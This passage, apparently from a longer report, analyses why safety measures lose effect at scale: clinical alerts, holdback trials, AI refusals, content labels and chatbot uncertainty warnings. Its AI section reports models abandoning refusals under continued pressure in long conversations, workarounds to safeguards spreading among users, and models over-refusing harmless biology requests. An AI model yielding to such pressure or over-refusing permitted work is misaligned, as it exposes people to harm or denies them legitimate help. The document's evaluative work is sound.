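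Frequent checks produce false alarms. If each monthly check has a 5 per cent chance of signalling a decline that isn't there, the chance of at least one false signal in a year is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46 per cent. Requiring two bad months in a row reduces that chance to less than 3 per cent, but delays the response to a real decline.

The company should test the redesign against the old version, again with random assignment, for at least as long as the original decline took, because a new look revives attention for a while whether or not the design is better.

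### The ethics of withholding a safety measure

If a holdback group of 19,400 people doesn't get the warning, about 39 more of them would be injured in a year if the warning prevents 20 injuries per 10,000 people, and about 78 if it prevents the full 40. They would bear this risk for the benefit of others, and most users of a product never know that they are in a test. But without a holdback, the company might never find out that the warning prevents only 20 injuries per 10,000 instead of 40, a difference of 20,000 more people injured each year among 10 million users.

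Withholding a safety measure to test its effect is easiest to justify when its benefit is in doubt. Pilot results are less certain than they seem, and some measures do harm, as the kidney alerts may have done at non-teaching hospitals. The case for withholding is weakest when the evidence is already good and the harm is death or permanent injury, so nobody should withhold working brakes to measure their effect. In cases between these, an independent review, a fixed end date and a limit on the number of extra injuries would make withholding easier to defend.

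There are several ways to learn about a decline while withholding less:

- **Delay.** In a random-order rollout, everyone eventually gets the measure. Nickless, Voysey and Yu (2015), in *Mixed effects approach to the analysis of the stepped wedge*, say this can be the more ethical choice when people expect the measure to do more good than harm.
- **Two versions.** Everyone gets a warning, but the design or frequency varies. This reveals which version lasts longer, though not what either achieves compared with nothing.
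- **Short gaps.** Each person goes without the measure for a few days, which spreads the risk. But people who have just lost a measure may act differently from people who never had it, so the result includes the skilling effect.
- **Cases near the cut-off.** If an alert fires at a risk score of 41, patients who score 40 are nearly the same as those who score 41. Comparing the two groups withholds nothing from anyone who would normally get the alert, but it says little about patients at much higher risk.
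- **Test alerts.** The simulated cases described earlier show whether staff still respond.

### Matching causes to comparisons

No single trial can detect every cause of decline, so a team should start with the causes it considers most likely and choose comparisons that test for them.

| Possible cause | Comparison that would detect it |
|---|---|
| Selective reporting of large results | The first pilot, and a repeat that the organisers report whatever it finds |
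| Unrepresentative sites or volunteers | The pilot sites, and sites chosen at random |
| Poorer delivery | Sites with specialist staff and sites with routine staff, assigned at random |
| Novelty | First-time and experienced users on the same date, in groups that see the measure at different rates |
| Habituation | Experienced and first-time users on the same date, then experienced users again after a break or a change of design |
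| Alert fatigue | The same alert on its own and among all the usual alerts, assigned at random |
| Over-reliance | Experienced and first-time users, in cases where the advice is wrong |
| Loss of skill | People who have just lost the measure, and people who never had it |
| Loss of contrast | Protected people in places with high coverage and in places with low coverage |
| Harm that moves to others | Unprotected people in covered places, and people in places with no coverage |
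| Riskier behaviour | Speed, following distance or similar habits among people with and without the measure, over several months |
| Changes unrelated to exposure | First-time users at launch, and first-time users a year later, each against people without the measure |

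## Apply the steps to AI refusals

A refusal, in which an AI model declines a request because the answer could cause harm, takes effect whether or not the user is paying attention. As with automatic braking, habituation should therefore not weaken the refusal itself.

Refusals can still lose effect in other ways. Real requests differ from test requests, especially in long conversations. Users learn which requests get through and tell each other, or they switch to another model. Developers may also make a model refuse less when people complain that it blocks harmless requests.

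### How developers test refusals

Before release, developers send a model a set of harmful requests and count how many it refuses. They also send harmless requests on sensitive topics to measure excessive refusal, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the first test.

A single refusal rate can combine the effects of three mechanisms, according to *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026). A classifier, usually a smaller AI system, may block the request, the model may refuse it, or a filter may block the finished answer. On a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, a classifier blocked 17.4 per cent of requests to Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2 per cent. Testing the model alone would have missed nearly three-quarters of these refusals.

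The measured refusal rate also depends on how refusals are counted. Searching for typical refusal phrases gave a rate of 32.8 per cent for GPT-5 mini, but judging each answer as a whole gave 20.9 per cent, because the model often opened with a refusal and then answered anyway.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests built from real conversations in which the company's existing models had not responded well. OpenAI introduced these tests because its models were close to the maximum score on older ones. It warns that the error rates do not represent average use, and it runs the tests without the classifiers that protect the live product. Readers can use the scores to compare the safety of two models on hard cases, but not to predict how often either will fail in use.

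### Test scores and real use

The best public data on real use come from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI used an AI grader to count unsafe answers in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The table compares those counts with the share of hard test prompts that each model failed.

| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
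|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content, tests failed (%) | 5.4 | 6.6 | 3.9 | 6.7 |
| Sexual content, per 100,000 live answers | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Violent wrongdoing, tests failed (%) | 1.8 | 4.1 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| Violent wrongdoing, per 100,000 live answers | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate, tests failed (%) | 11.7 | 15.9 | 2.1 | 5.7 |
| Hate, per 100,000 live answers | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |

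For sexual content and violent wrongdoing, the test result and the live rate moved in opposite directions in five of the six changes between models. For hate, they moved together every time. Across the nine categories the team compared, the tests predicted the direction of 16 of 27 changes.

The live figures measure the share of all answers that were unsafe, so they rise when more people make harmful requests, even if the model refuses the same share of those requests. They also exclude business customers, temporary chats and people who do not let OpenAI use their data for improvements, and users who want to hide a request may be more common in those groups. Nobody can calculate from these data what share of harmful requests the models refused.

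Williams and colleagues also tested a better way to forecast. They took recent real conversations, removed the last answer and had the new model write its own. Of the 13 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this replay correctly predicted the direction of 12, compared with 7 for the hard prompts. The comparison slightly favors the replay, because three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where no model had failed any test and the score could not change. The replay predicted exact rates less well than it predicted direction. For GPT-5.4, it did no better on average than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model.

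A single check after launch isn't enough either. In the typical category, the rate of unsafe answers varied more while a single model was deployed than it changed from one model to the next. OpenAI updated its instructions to the models during those months, so shifts in what users asked explain only part of the variation.

### Long conversations

OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. ChatGPT might suggest a suicide hotline at first but give an unsafe answer many messages later.

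*BLINDSPOT* (2026) measured how often AI agents that had refused a dangerous request later complied under continued pressure. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in at most 10 per cent of cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 47 per cent and Mistral Large 3 in 60 per cent. Opus 4.6 refused at first in 76 per cent of all conversations and later complied in 8 per cent of those, so its refusal held in about 70 per cent of all conversations. GPT-4o refused at first in 57 per cent, but its refusal held in less than 43 per cent.

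Ordinary follow-up questions can have a similar effect. *TAF-MED* (2026) ran 4,000 conversations in which the user planned to treat a medical problem without a doctor. The first answer was safe in 2,915 of them, but a later answer was unsafe in 61 per cent of those. A test limited to first answers would have wrongly ranked one model as safer than GPT-5.4 Mini, because fewer of its first answers were unsafe (26 against 34 per cent). When its first answer was safe, that model gave an unsafe answer later in 96 per cent of conversations, compared with 71 per cent for GPT-5.4 Mini.

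*Useless but Safe?* (2026) found that conversations ended with similar harmfulness scores whether or not they began with a flat refusal. But in its statistical model, a safer first answer predicted a safer conversation, so tests of first answers have some value.

These studies used scripted or simulated users, and most real conversations may be too short for the problem to arise. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report that about two-thirds of a sample of chats from 2023 and 2024 had no more than two user messages. But people who are in distress or determined to get a dangerous answer may be the ones who have longer conversations.

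This weakness is at least partly reversible. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported that new training had increased safe responses in long test conversations by 50 per cent for suicide and self-harm and by 16 per cent for harm to others. The company did not give the rates before the new training, and the results come from difficult internal tests, so the improvement in real use is unknown.

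### Retries and shared workarounds

AI models generate text partly at random, so the same model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) used this as a natural experiment to compare how users behaved after refusals and after answers to nearly identical requests. The data covered 15 mostly older models. Results were precise enough for 13 combinations of model and dataset. In seven of these, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect.

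Many users who stayed after a refusal tried again. In one group of GPT-3.5 Turbo users, 78 per cent of the messages written after a refusal repeated or escalated the request. This figure is probably too high for ordinary customers, because those users had unusually risky conversations and both datasets came from sites that attract enthusiasts and testers.

If a model refused a request 95 per cent of the time and each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be

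1 − 0.95^10 = 0.40.

A model refuses some requests every time, which lowers the average chance of getting an answer, but a user who learns from each failure can do better than that average. OpenAI accounts for this in one of its tests by giving automated attackers multiple attempts and passing the model only if every attempt fails.

Workarounds matter more at full deployment than in a pilot, because more people look for them and everyone can use what one person finds. In June 2026, the American government put export controls on Claude Fable 5 three days after Anthropic released it, having learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic suspended the model and trained a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also blocks more harmless programming requests.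 No developer appears to have published how fast such workarounds spread, or what share of refusals they defeat over months of use.

### Loosening after complaints

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions. When the classifier blocks a question, the system passes it to a less capable model. Two months after the launch, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that a retrained classifier had cut these transfers by about 85 per cent. The company said the new version would still generally catch harmful questions, but did not publish the share it misses.

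Without that share, we can't tell from the 85 per cent figure whether safety fell. Suppose users ask 100,000 biology questions, of which 100 are dangerous. The first classifier blocks all 100,000. The second blocks 15,000, whether it catches 95 of the dangerous questions or only 80. To find the ones it missed, a reviewer would have to read thousands of the 85,000 allowed questions for each dangerous one. Sending the classifier test questions that it ought to block takes much less work.

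Newer models sometimes refuse more than their predecessors. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave 141 biology research prompts to successive versions of Claude Opus. Version 4.7 refused 23 prompts that version 4.6 had answered, answered none that version 4.6 had refused, and was no better at catching harmful requests. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that newer GPT and Claude models refused less than their predecessors, while a newer model from the Chinese Qwen family refused slightly more.

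A developer can also reduce both kinds of error at once. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. Loosening is therefore a risk to measure at each update, and forecasters should not assume that refusals will steadily become less effective.

### From requests refused to harm prevented

A refusal prevents harm only if the user would have done harm with the answer and cannot get similar help elsewhere. As a first estimate, assume that every harmful request is equally likely to lead to harm. Then

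share of harm prevented = share refused in use × (1 − share of refused users who get help elsewhere).

Suppose a model refuses 95 per cent of harmful requests in tests and 80 per cent in use, and half of those refused get help elsewhere. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, the model answers 200. Another 400 users get help elsewhere, and 400 get none. The refusals prevent

0.80 × 0.5 = 0.40,

or 40 per cent of the harm. Anyone who took the test result as the expected effect would find a remaining share of 42 per cent (40 / 95), and most of the loss would come from switching.

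The 40 per cent estimate is probably too high because it assumes that all requests are equally dangerous. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 requests come from people who would cause harm, and these people try harder, so 90 per cent of those refused find help elsewhere. The model refuses 80 of these people and 72 get help anyway, so refusals prevent only 8 per cent of the harm. But if the other source is only half as useful as the model, and harm is proportional to help, the estimate in the first example rises from 40 to 60 per cent.

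No published study seems to have measured how many refused users get equivalent help elsewhere. Kireyev's data show that some users leave after a refusal, but not whether they give up or switch. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of its blocks. Those users' requests may have been legitimate. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that refusal behaviour differs more between model families than within them, so a user refused by one company's model may get an answer from another's.

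Evidence about what other models can do is better. When Anthropic examined the Amazon report, it found that several less capable models could identify the same software flaws as Fable 5. Every model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could also produce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Refusing that request would have prevented almost no harm. In biology, by contrast, Anthropic believes Fable 5 could give a malicious user abilities not available anywhere else. If that is right, a refusal could prevent nearly all the harm the answer would have caused, at least until another model can do the same.

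### If every provider refuses

Switching providers helps refused users less when the other providers refuse too, so universal adoption can make each refusal more effective. The next table continues the first example, in which half of the refused users look elsewhere. It assumes that the providers' mistakes are independent.

| Other providers | Refused users who get help (%) | Harm prevented (%) |
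|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 50 | 40 |
| All refuse 80 per cent, and the user tries one | 10 | 72 |
| All refuse 80 per cent, and the user tries five | 34 | 53 |
| One equally capable model never refuses | 50 | 40 |

The first row is a pilot by one company. If all its competitors adopted the same refusals, the effect could nearly double, although no single refusal rate had changed. The gain would be smaller if the same workaround worked on several companies' models.

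Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can bring back the situation in the last row. Users can alter these models and run them without a classifier, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Refusals by every online service would still stop people who lack the skill or equipment to run a model themselves. For everyone else, refusals mainly protect against the misuse of abilities that open models do not yet have. As open models improve, refusals can prevent less harm even if every refusal rate stays the same.

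### What a pre-release evaluation should add

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned refusals and measured harm. One reason, according to Kireyev, is that the developer would have to answer risky requests it would otherwise refuse. Long-run evidence is also missing, since OpenAI's live data cover only about eight months. Before release, developers can still collect much of the information needed for a forecast.

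Developers should replay a random sample of recent real conversations through the complete system, including its classifiers, and estimate what share of the harmful requests it refuses. Outside researchers can do something similar with public chat logs. Sheahan and Carroll found that estimates from such logs were within about a factor of three of the live rates on average, though much less accurate for agents that use tools. Hard test prompts are still necessary for rare dangers, because a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

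The evaluation should also report how many first refusals still hold at the end of a long conversation, and how many hold after 10 or 100 attempts. To measure substitutes, the team can give the same requests to rival services and the best open models, and have experts judge how much extra help the new model would have provided. Anthropic has proposed rating workarounds in a similar way, by how far they take a user beyond existing tools.

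Until such figures exist, an honest forecast has a very wide range. If a model refuses 70 to 90 per cent of harmful requests in use, and 30 to 90 per cent of refused users get help elsewhere, refusals prevent between

0.70 × 0.10 = 0.07 and 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.63

of the harm. Most of that range comes from switching. With switching fixed at 50 per cent, the uncertainty about refusals moves the result only between 35 and 45 per cent. With refusals fixed at 80 per cent, the uncertainty about switching moves it between 8 and 56 per cent. A developer that wants a better forecast would therefore learn more from testing substitutes than from measuring its own refusal rate more precisely.

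## Apply the steps to content labels

A label on a post works only through the people who read it, unlike a refusal, which works whether or not the user notices it. A falsity label, such as "Disputed" or "FALSE", means that fact-checkers have rejected a claim. An origin label, such as "AI-generated", indicates how someone made a text or image, not whether it is accurate.

Platforms use falsity labels to make people less likely to believe or share a claim. The purpose of origin labels is less settled. Some supporters only want people to know what they are looking at, while others hope a label will make people harder to deceive or less trusting of the account behind the post. A label can achieve one aim and fail at another, so an evaluator must choose the outcome before comparing a trial with a rollout.

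### What labels change in experiments

In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues asked 5,271 Americans to judge 24 headlines, half of them invented. One group saw no labels, and the other saw a "Disputed" tag on half of the invented headlines. The tag lowered belief in a false headline by 3.2 points on a 100-point scale. A second experiment, with 1,568 people who were willing to share political content, used a red "FALSE" stamp. Participants would consider sharing 29.8 per cent of the false headlines when there were no stamps, but 16.1 per cent of stamped ones.

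Origin labels can lower belief too. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, six with real photographs and six with images that AI had generated or altered. Two of the three groups saw labels on half of the AI images. The label "AI-generated" lowered belief that the event had happened by 9.1 points out of 100, and "Misleading" by 9.3. The team suggests that people treat any label as a sign to be careful. But in an earlier American experiment they describe, "Manipulated" had about twice the effect of "AI-generated".

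The results for text are weaker. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested a news article about a proposed policy on a random sample of British adults. An AI label made the article seem less accurate but did not change support for the policy. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on 1,601 Americans. According to the study's 2025 preprint, 94.6 per cent of those who saw an authorship label believed it, yet the labels had no significant effect on their attitudes, judgements of accuracy or willingness to share the message. The labels succeeded in informing people about authorship, but they gave so little protection from persuasion that there was hardly any effect to lose at scale.

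Origin labels also reduce belief in true claims. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) found that labels on AI images made people less likely to believe the accompanying claims, whether true or false. In an experiment with 433 people, Lin and Zhang found that an AI label lowered the credibility of correct science posts and raised that of incorrect ones. The increase for incorrect posts is unlikely to hold everywhere, since most studies of false content find that labels reduce belief or leave it unchanged. But a trial that tests only false posts will miss the loss of belief in true ones and make an origin label look better than it is.

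### When a missing label raises belief

Labels also affect posts that don't have them. In Pennycook and colleagues' first experiment, the tags raised belief in untagged headlines by 1.1 points, about a third as much as they lowered belief in tagged ones. In the second experiment, willingness to share unstamped false headlines rose from 29.8 to 36.2 per cent. The team calls this the implied truth effect. Some people conclude that fact-checkers have examined an unlabelled headline and found nothing wrong. Of the participants asked about this in the first experiment, 21.5 per cent said that untagged headlines had been checked and verified.

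Drawing some conclusion from a missing label is reasonable. Suppose half of all headlines are false, and fact-checkers label a share *c* of the false ones and never label a true one by mistake. Someone who knows this should judge the chance that an unlabelled headline is true to be

0.5 / [0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − *c*)] = 1 / (2 − *c*).

That is 53 per cent if fact-checkers label a tenth of false headlines, 67 per cent if they label half and 91 per cent if they label nine-tenths. The implied truth effect should therefore grow as fact-checkers label a larger share of false headlines.

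In this simplified version of Pennycook and colleagues' model, labels still do more good than harm at any level of coverage if readers know what that level is. With half of the false headlines labelled, a reader believes none of those and gives the others a 67 per cent chance of being true, so average belief in false headlines falls from 50 per cent to 33. Labels can do more harm than good if readers overestimate coverage. If readers think that fact-checkers label half of false headlines but they label only a tenth, average belief in false headlines rises from 50 per cent to 0.9 × 67 = 60 per cent.

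Labelling true headlines as well as false ones removes the ambiguity. In a third group of the second experiment, three-quarters of the true headlines had a "TRUE" stamp. The stamps raised willingness to share those headlines from 40.9 to 46.0 per cent. Unstamped headlines no longer gained from the missing label, and people were slightly less willing to share them than when no headlines had stamps. The drawback is that someone has to check the true headlines too.

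Pawelczyk and colleagues found the same kind of spillover with AI labels. People who saw labels on some AI images believed unlabelled images 1.9 points more, about a fifth of the direct effect. Part of this increase was warranted, because some of the unlabelled images were real photographs. Belief rose by 2.4 points for real photographs and by 1.1 points for unlabelled AI images. The second increase was not statistically significant, and the sample was too small to establish that the two increases differ.

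### The coverage calculation

Suppose a label lowers belief in a false item by 10 points, and seeing labels elsewhere raises belief in an unlabelled false item by 2. These round figures are close to Pawelczyk and colleagues' results. If the platform labels a share *c* of false items, the average change in belief is

−10 × *c* + 2 × (1 − *c*).

At 50 per cent coverage, belief in false items falls by an average of 4 points. At 17 per cent the average change is about zero, and below that labels increase belief in false items overall. Reporting only the 10-point fall on labelled items would therefore overstate the effect at 50 per cent coverage by a factor of 2.5.

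The same calculation gives a break-even point for each experiment, the coverage at which the two effects cancel out.

| Label and outcome | Labelled items (points) | Unlabelled items (points) | Break-even coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Disputed", belief | −3.2 | +1.1 | 26 |
| "FALSE", sharing false headlines | −13.7 | +6.4 | 32 |
| "AI-generated", belief | −9.1 | +1.9 | 17 |

The last figure is imprecise. The 95 per cent interval for the effect on unlabelled images runs from 0.6 to 3.1 points, which puts the break-even point anywhere from 6 to 25 per cent.

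A more basic weakness is that the calculation holds the effect on unlabelled items constant. If it grows in proportion to coverage and reaches 2 points at 50 per cent, the results change most where coverage is low:

| Coverage (%) | Average change, constant 2-point rise | Average change, rise grows with coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.8 | −0.6 |
| 17 | 0.0 | −1.1 |
| 33 | −2.0 | −2.4 |
| 50 | −4.0 | −4.0 |
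| 75 | −7.0 | −6.8 |
| 90 | −8.8 | −8.6 |

If the rise grows with coverage, there is no break-even point, because people conclude almost nothing from a missing label when labels are rare. The middle column is more realistic if people don't know how rare labels are. Pennycook and colleagues' experiments had 50 and 75 per cent coverage, and the effect on unlabelled items was larger in the second. But the second experiment also had a bolder label, an explanation of how the labels worked and a different outcome, so the comparison does not show that coverage caused the increase.

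Coverage should also be measured in views instead of posts. If a platform labels half of its false posts, but only after they have received three-quarters of their views, people see a label in 12.5 per cent of views of false posts. The average change per view is then −10 × 0.125 + 2 × 0.875 = +0.5 points, instead of the −4 points calculated by counting posts, so the labels slightly increase belief in false posts.

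### How much platforms label

*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026), an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, has the best recent data on coverage. The researchers collected 10,722 posts on topics such as elections and public health, and experts examined 500 of them. Deepfakes here are generated or altered images, sound or video that people could mistake for a record of something real. Platforms had labelled only 33 per cent of the deepfakes the experts identified. The median deepfake had 160,000 views.

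The researchers also uploaded the output of ten popular AI tools, with the standard hidden marks that identify it as AI-made. The platforms labelled 61 per cent of these uploads and often removed the marks afterwards. They probably label ordinary deepfakes less often than the test uploads, because many deepfakes have lost their marks before they reach the platform.

If Pawelczyk and colleagues' figures applied to all deepfakes, the average fall in belief at 33 per cent coverage would be

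9.1 × 0.33 − 1.9 × 0.67 = 1.7 points.

That is 19 per cent of the effect on a labelled image, assuming people respond to the label as strongly in a busy feed as in a survey. At 61 per cent coverage, the fall would be 4.8 points, or 53 per cent. Incomplete coverage can therefore remove most of a label's effect even before users become habituated to it.

Coverage has probably improved. Earlier audits that Rijsbosch and colleagues review found labels on at most about half of AI-made posts, and creators had applied most of those labels themselves. Platforms had applied a greater share of the labels in the 2026 audit. These audits used different samples and definitions, so they cannot show how fast coverage is rising.

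Field data on how people respond to labels mostly cover likes and comments. *Made with AI* (2025) combined six experiments with engagement data from TikTok after it introduced AI disclosures, and found that disclosure reduced engagement. People felt less connected to a creator who seemed to have made less effort. Sherlock Communications' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?* reports a 7 to 8 per cent drop in likes from what appears to be the same study, and notes that other studies found no change. These results show that some users notice the labels, but not whether fewer people were deceived, because harmless posts lose likes too.

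### Judging without help

Labels could also affect how well people judge posts for themselves. No study appears to have followed the same people's responses to AI labels for months, but researchers at the MIT Media Lab followed 67 people for four weeks as they judged pairs of headlines and images, sometimes with an AI chatbot's help. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* reports that participants were 21 per cent more accurate at detecting fake news with the chatbot. By the fourth week, their unaided accuracy on new items was 15 percentage points lower than before the study. About a quarter felt they were improving even as their performance declined.

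The two figures are on different scales. If people started with 70 per cent accuracy, for example, a 21 per cent improvement would be about 15 points, as large as the loss. The chatbot would then help overall only if people used it for more than half of what they read.

The 15-point decline resembles the loss of skill that Wang and Baiocchi's staggered trials would detect, but it comes from comparing people with their own earlier performance, so harder items in the last week or boredom with the task could explain part of it. The study was also small, with only about 50 checked news items, and its participants came from the United States and the United Kingdom.

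The loss of unaided judgement may depend on how the help is given. People who used chatbots that asked guiding questions were later better at judging alone than people whose chatbots gave them answers, although the questions took longer. A falsity label is more like a direct answer, but people may rely on it less than on a chatbot because it appears on only some posts and they don't have to ask for it. If labels did weaken unaided judgement, people would judge unlabelled posts less well, which would add to the implied truth effect. A trial that stopped showing labels to different groups on different dates could check for this.

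### What the law requires

Most of the new laws concern origin labels. In the European Union, the AI Act's labelling duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) lists deepfakes and AI-written text on matters of public interest among the content that needs a clear label. Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes final voluntary code of practice* explains that such text needs a label only if nobody has reviewed it or taken editorial control.

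Companies that supply generative AI must also mark its output in a machine-readable form that platforms can detect but users cannot see. In July 2026 the European Union gave companies with systems already on the market another four months to add these marks. That extension ended on 2 December 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

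These rules leave large gaps. The duty to label deepfakes does not apply to people acting in a purely personal capacity, which could exempt many social media users. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to reduce serious risks to society. It lists labels as one way to do so but does not strictly require them.

China's rules are broader. Since September 2025, China has required AI-made text, images, audio and video to carry visible or embedded identifiers (Xinhua, *China cracks down on AI misuse*, 2026). Creators on the video app Douyin must declare their use of AI, and the platform looks for and labels AI content they don't declare (Caixin Global, *China enforces AI content labeling rules to curb misuse*, 2025). Since 1 September 2026, every episode of an AI-made micro-drama has also needed a prominent notice (Hong Kong China News Agency, *中國9月起施行新規*, 2026).

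In the United States, a 2023 presidential order promoted watermarking standards, but the next administration repealed it in 2025. Rijsbosch and colleagues list California, alongside the EU and China, among the jurisdictions that have made marking or disclosure a legal requirement.

### When most posts carry a label

As more people use AI for ordinary writing and pictures, an origin label will become a weaker sign of deception. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 posts are misleading, and every post made with AI has a label:

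| | AI is rare | AI is common |
|---|---|---|
| Posts made with AI | 100 | 900 |
| Misleading posts made with AI | 40 | 48 |
| Labelled posts that mislead (%) | 40 | 5 |
| Unlabelled posts that mislead (%) | 1 | 2 |

Labelled posts are about 36 times as likely to mislead as unlabelled ones when AI content is rare, but less than three times as likely when it is common. This is the false-alarm problem from clinical alerts, even though every label is correct. If people still believed every labelled post 10 points less, 852 of the 900 posts they doubted would be accurate. If they learned to ignore the label, it would no longer protect them from the 48 misleading ones.

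The evidence suggests that people will respond less. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues with identical Airbnb host profiles. Attributing a profile to AI lowered trust in the host only when participants believed they were seeing a mixture of AI and human profiles. In the British experiment on news, reminding people beforehand about the use of AI reduced the label's effect. A pilot that labels a few posts in a mostly human feed will therefore probably overstate the response in a feed where nearly everything has a label. Habituation could reduce the response further, as it seems to have done with cigarette warnings.

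Comparisons over time do not yet show content labels losing effect. The label "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations in the American experiment of December 2023 and by 0.27 in the German one of April 2025. But the experiments took place in different countries and used different images, and only the German one included real photographs, which may have made the AI images stand out more.

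More labels also give creators more reason to avoid them. In Pawelczyk and colleagues' data, someone who removes the label from a false image regains the 9.1 points and may gain up to about 2 more because the lack of a label implies that an image is authentic. That second gain should grow as coverage rises. Copenhagen Business School's *AI labels reduce social media engagement* reports that identical posts got less engagement when they had an AI label, so honest creators lose out too. The loss was smaller for the label "AI-enhanced", which may lead some creators to understate how much AI they used. The messaging app WeChat already forbids users to remove or hide labels, according to Engadget's *Chinese social media platforms roll out labels for AI-generated material*.

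### The case for wide coverage

Supporters of universal labelling can reply that the implied truth effect does harm only while coverage is poor. If platforms label almost every AI image, a missing label becomes good evidence that a photograph is real. People could then trust authentic pictures of a war or a protest, even if they paid little attention to the labels on AI images. The larger gain for real photographs in the German experiment fits this argument.

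The argument is sound if the remaining unlabelled images are mostly real. But people who want to deceive are the most likely to remove the marks or use a tool that doesn't add any. Suppose AI produces 10,000 images, of which 100 are meant to deceive, and platforms label all the harmless ones but only 33 of the deceptive ones. Labels then cover 99.3 per cent of all the images but only 33 per cent of the deceptive ones. The other 67 would look more authentic than if no images were labelled. High coverage therefore helps only if it extends to deceptive images, and regulators should measure coverage of those separately.

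More specific labels would help with the loss of information. The EU's voluntary code offers separate icons for deepfakes, fully AI-made content and partly altered content. A deepfake icon could stay rare and informative even if AI were used in nearly every post. Clifford Chance's *Making AI transparency work* argues for a clear distinction between harmless synthetic content and content that misleads. However, people might not notice the difference, since the German participants responded the same way to "Misleading" and "AI-generated" labels.

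### How to test a label before rollout

A useful experiment would show different groups feeds that vary in both the share of posts made with AI (for example, 10, 50 or 90 per cent) and the share of those posts that are labelled (none, a third, two-thirds or all). Each feed should include true and false posts made with AI, and true and false posts made without it. The main outcome should be how much more people believe true posts than false ones across the whole feed, since a label that lowers belief in both equally does not help people tell them apart.

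The experiment should also last for weeks and let people scroll past posts without rating them, because a survey that asks about every image makes people look harder than they normally would. A platform can do this with its own users. *An Economic Experimental Study on the Impact of AI Tags* is the registered plan for such a trial on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, with one control group and four groups that see different AI labels. Adding groups with different levels of label coverage to such a trial would directly measure the effect on unlabelled posts and show whether it grows as labels spread.

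## Apply the steps to uncertainty warnings

Content labels appear on posts that people mostly come across by chance. Developers also attach warnings to chatbots' answers, which users have asked for and may act on within minutes. A standing disclaimer, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes", appears with every answer. A triggered warning appears only when software flags an answer as doubtful. Expressed uncertainty is part of the answer itself and can be words, numbers or graphics (*U-Lens*, 2026).

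### How often each warning appears and how often it is right

Suppose 50 of every 1,000 answers contain a serious error. A standing disclaimer accompanies all 1,000 answers, so its positive predictive value is 5 per cent. A triggered warning that flags 60 per cent of the errors and 10 per cent of the correct answers appears 125 times, 30 of them on answers with a serious error. Suppose also that the model expresses doubt in 50 answers, of which 20 are wrong.

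The table assumes that a user reads 20 answers a day. In the earlier example, 150 exposures brought warning A close to its floor. The last column applies the rule for when an alert is worth checking, assuming a check takes two minutes.

| Warning | Shown per 1,000 answers | Right (%) | Days to 150 exposures | Checking pays if an error costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing disclaimer | 1,000 | 5 | 7.5 | 40 minutes |
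| Triggered warning | 125 | 24 | 60 | 8 minutes |
| Expressed doubt | 50 | 40 | 150 | 5 minutes |

On these figures, the response to a standing disclaimer should decline fastest, because people see it most often and have the least reason to act on it. The response to expressed doubt should decline slowest, but only if the doubt tracks real errors. If a model hedges out of habit in 600 answers and 30 of them are wrong, the hedging gives users no more information than a standing disclaimer. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* similarly found that, for ten fictional eye emergencies, the share of DeepSeek R1's answers with a disclaimer had almost no relation to the share that were potentially harmful.

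A standing disclaimer may also have little effect to begin with. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used the chatbot's diagnostic advice.

### Uncertainty in the answer itself

Hedged answers can make people more cautious without making them more accurate. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research in which hedging lowered users' confidence and made them accept fewer answers, but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

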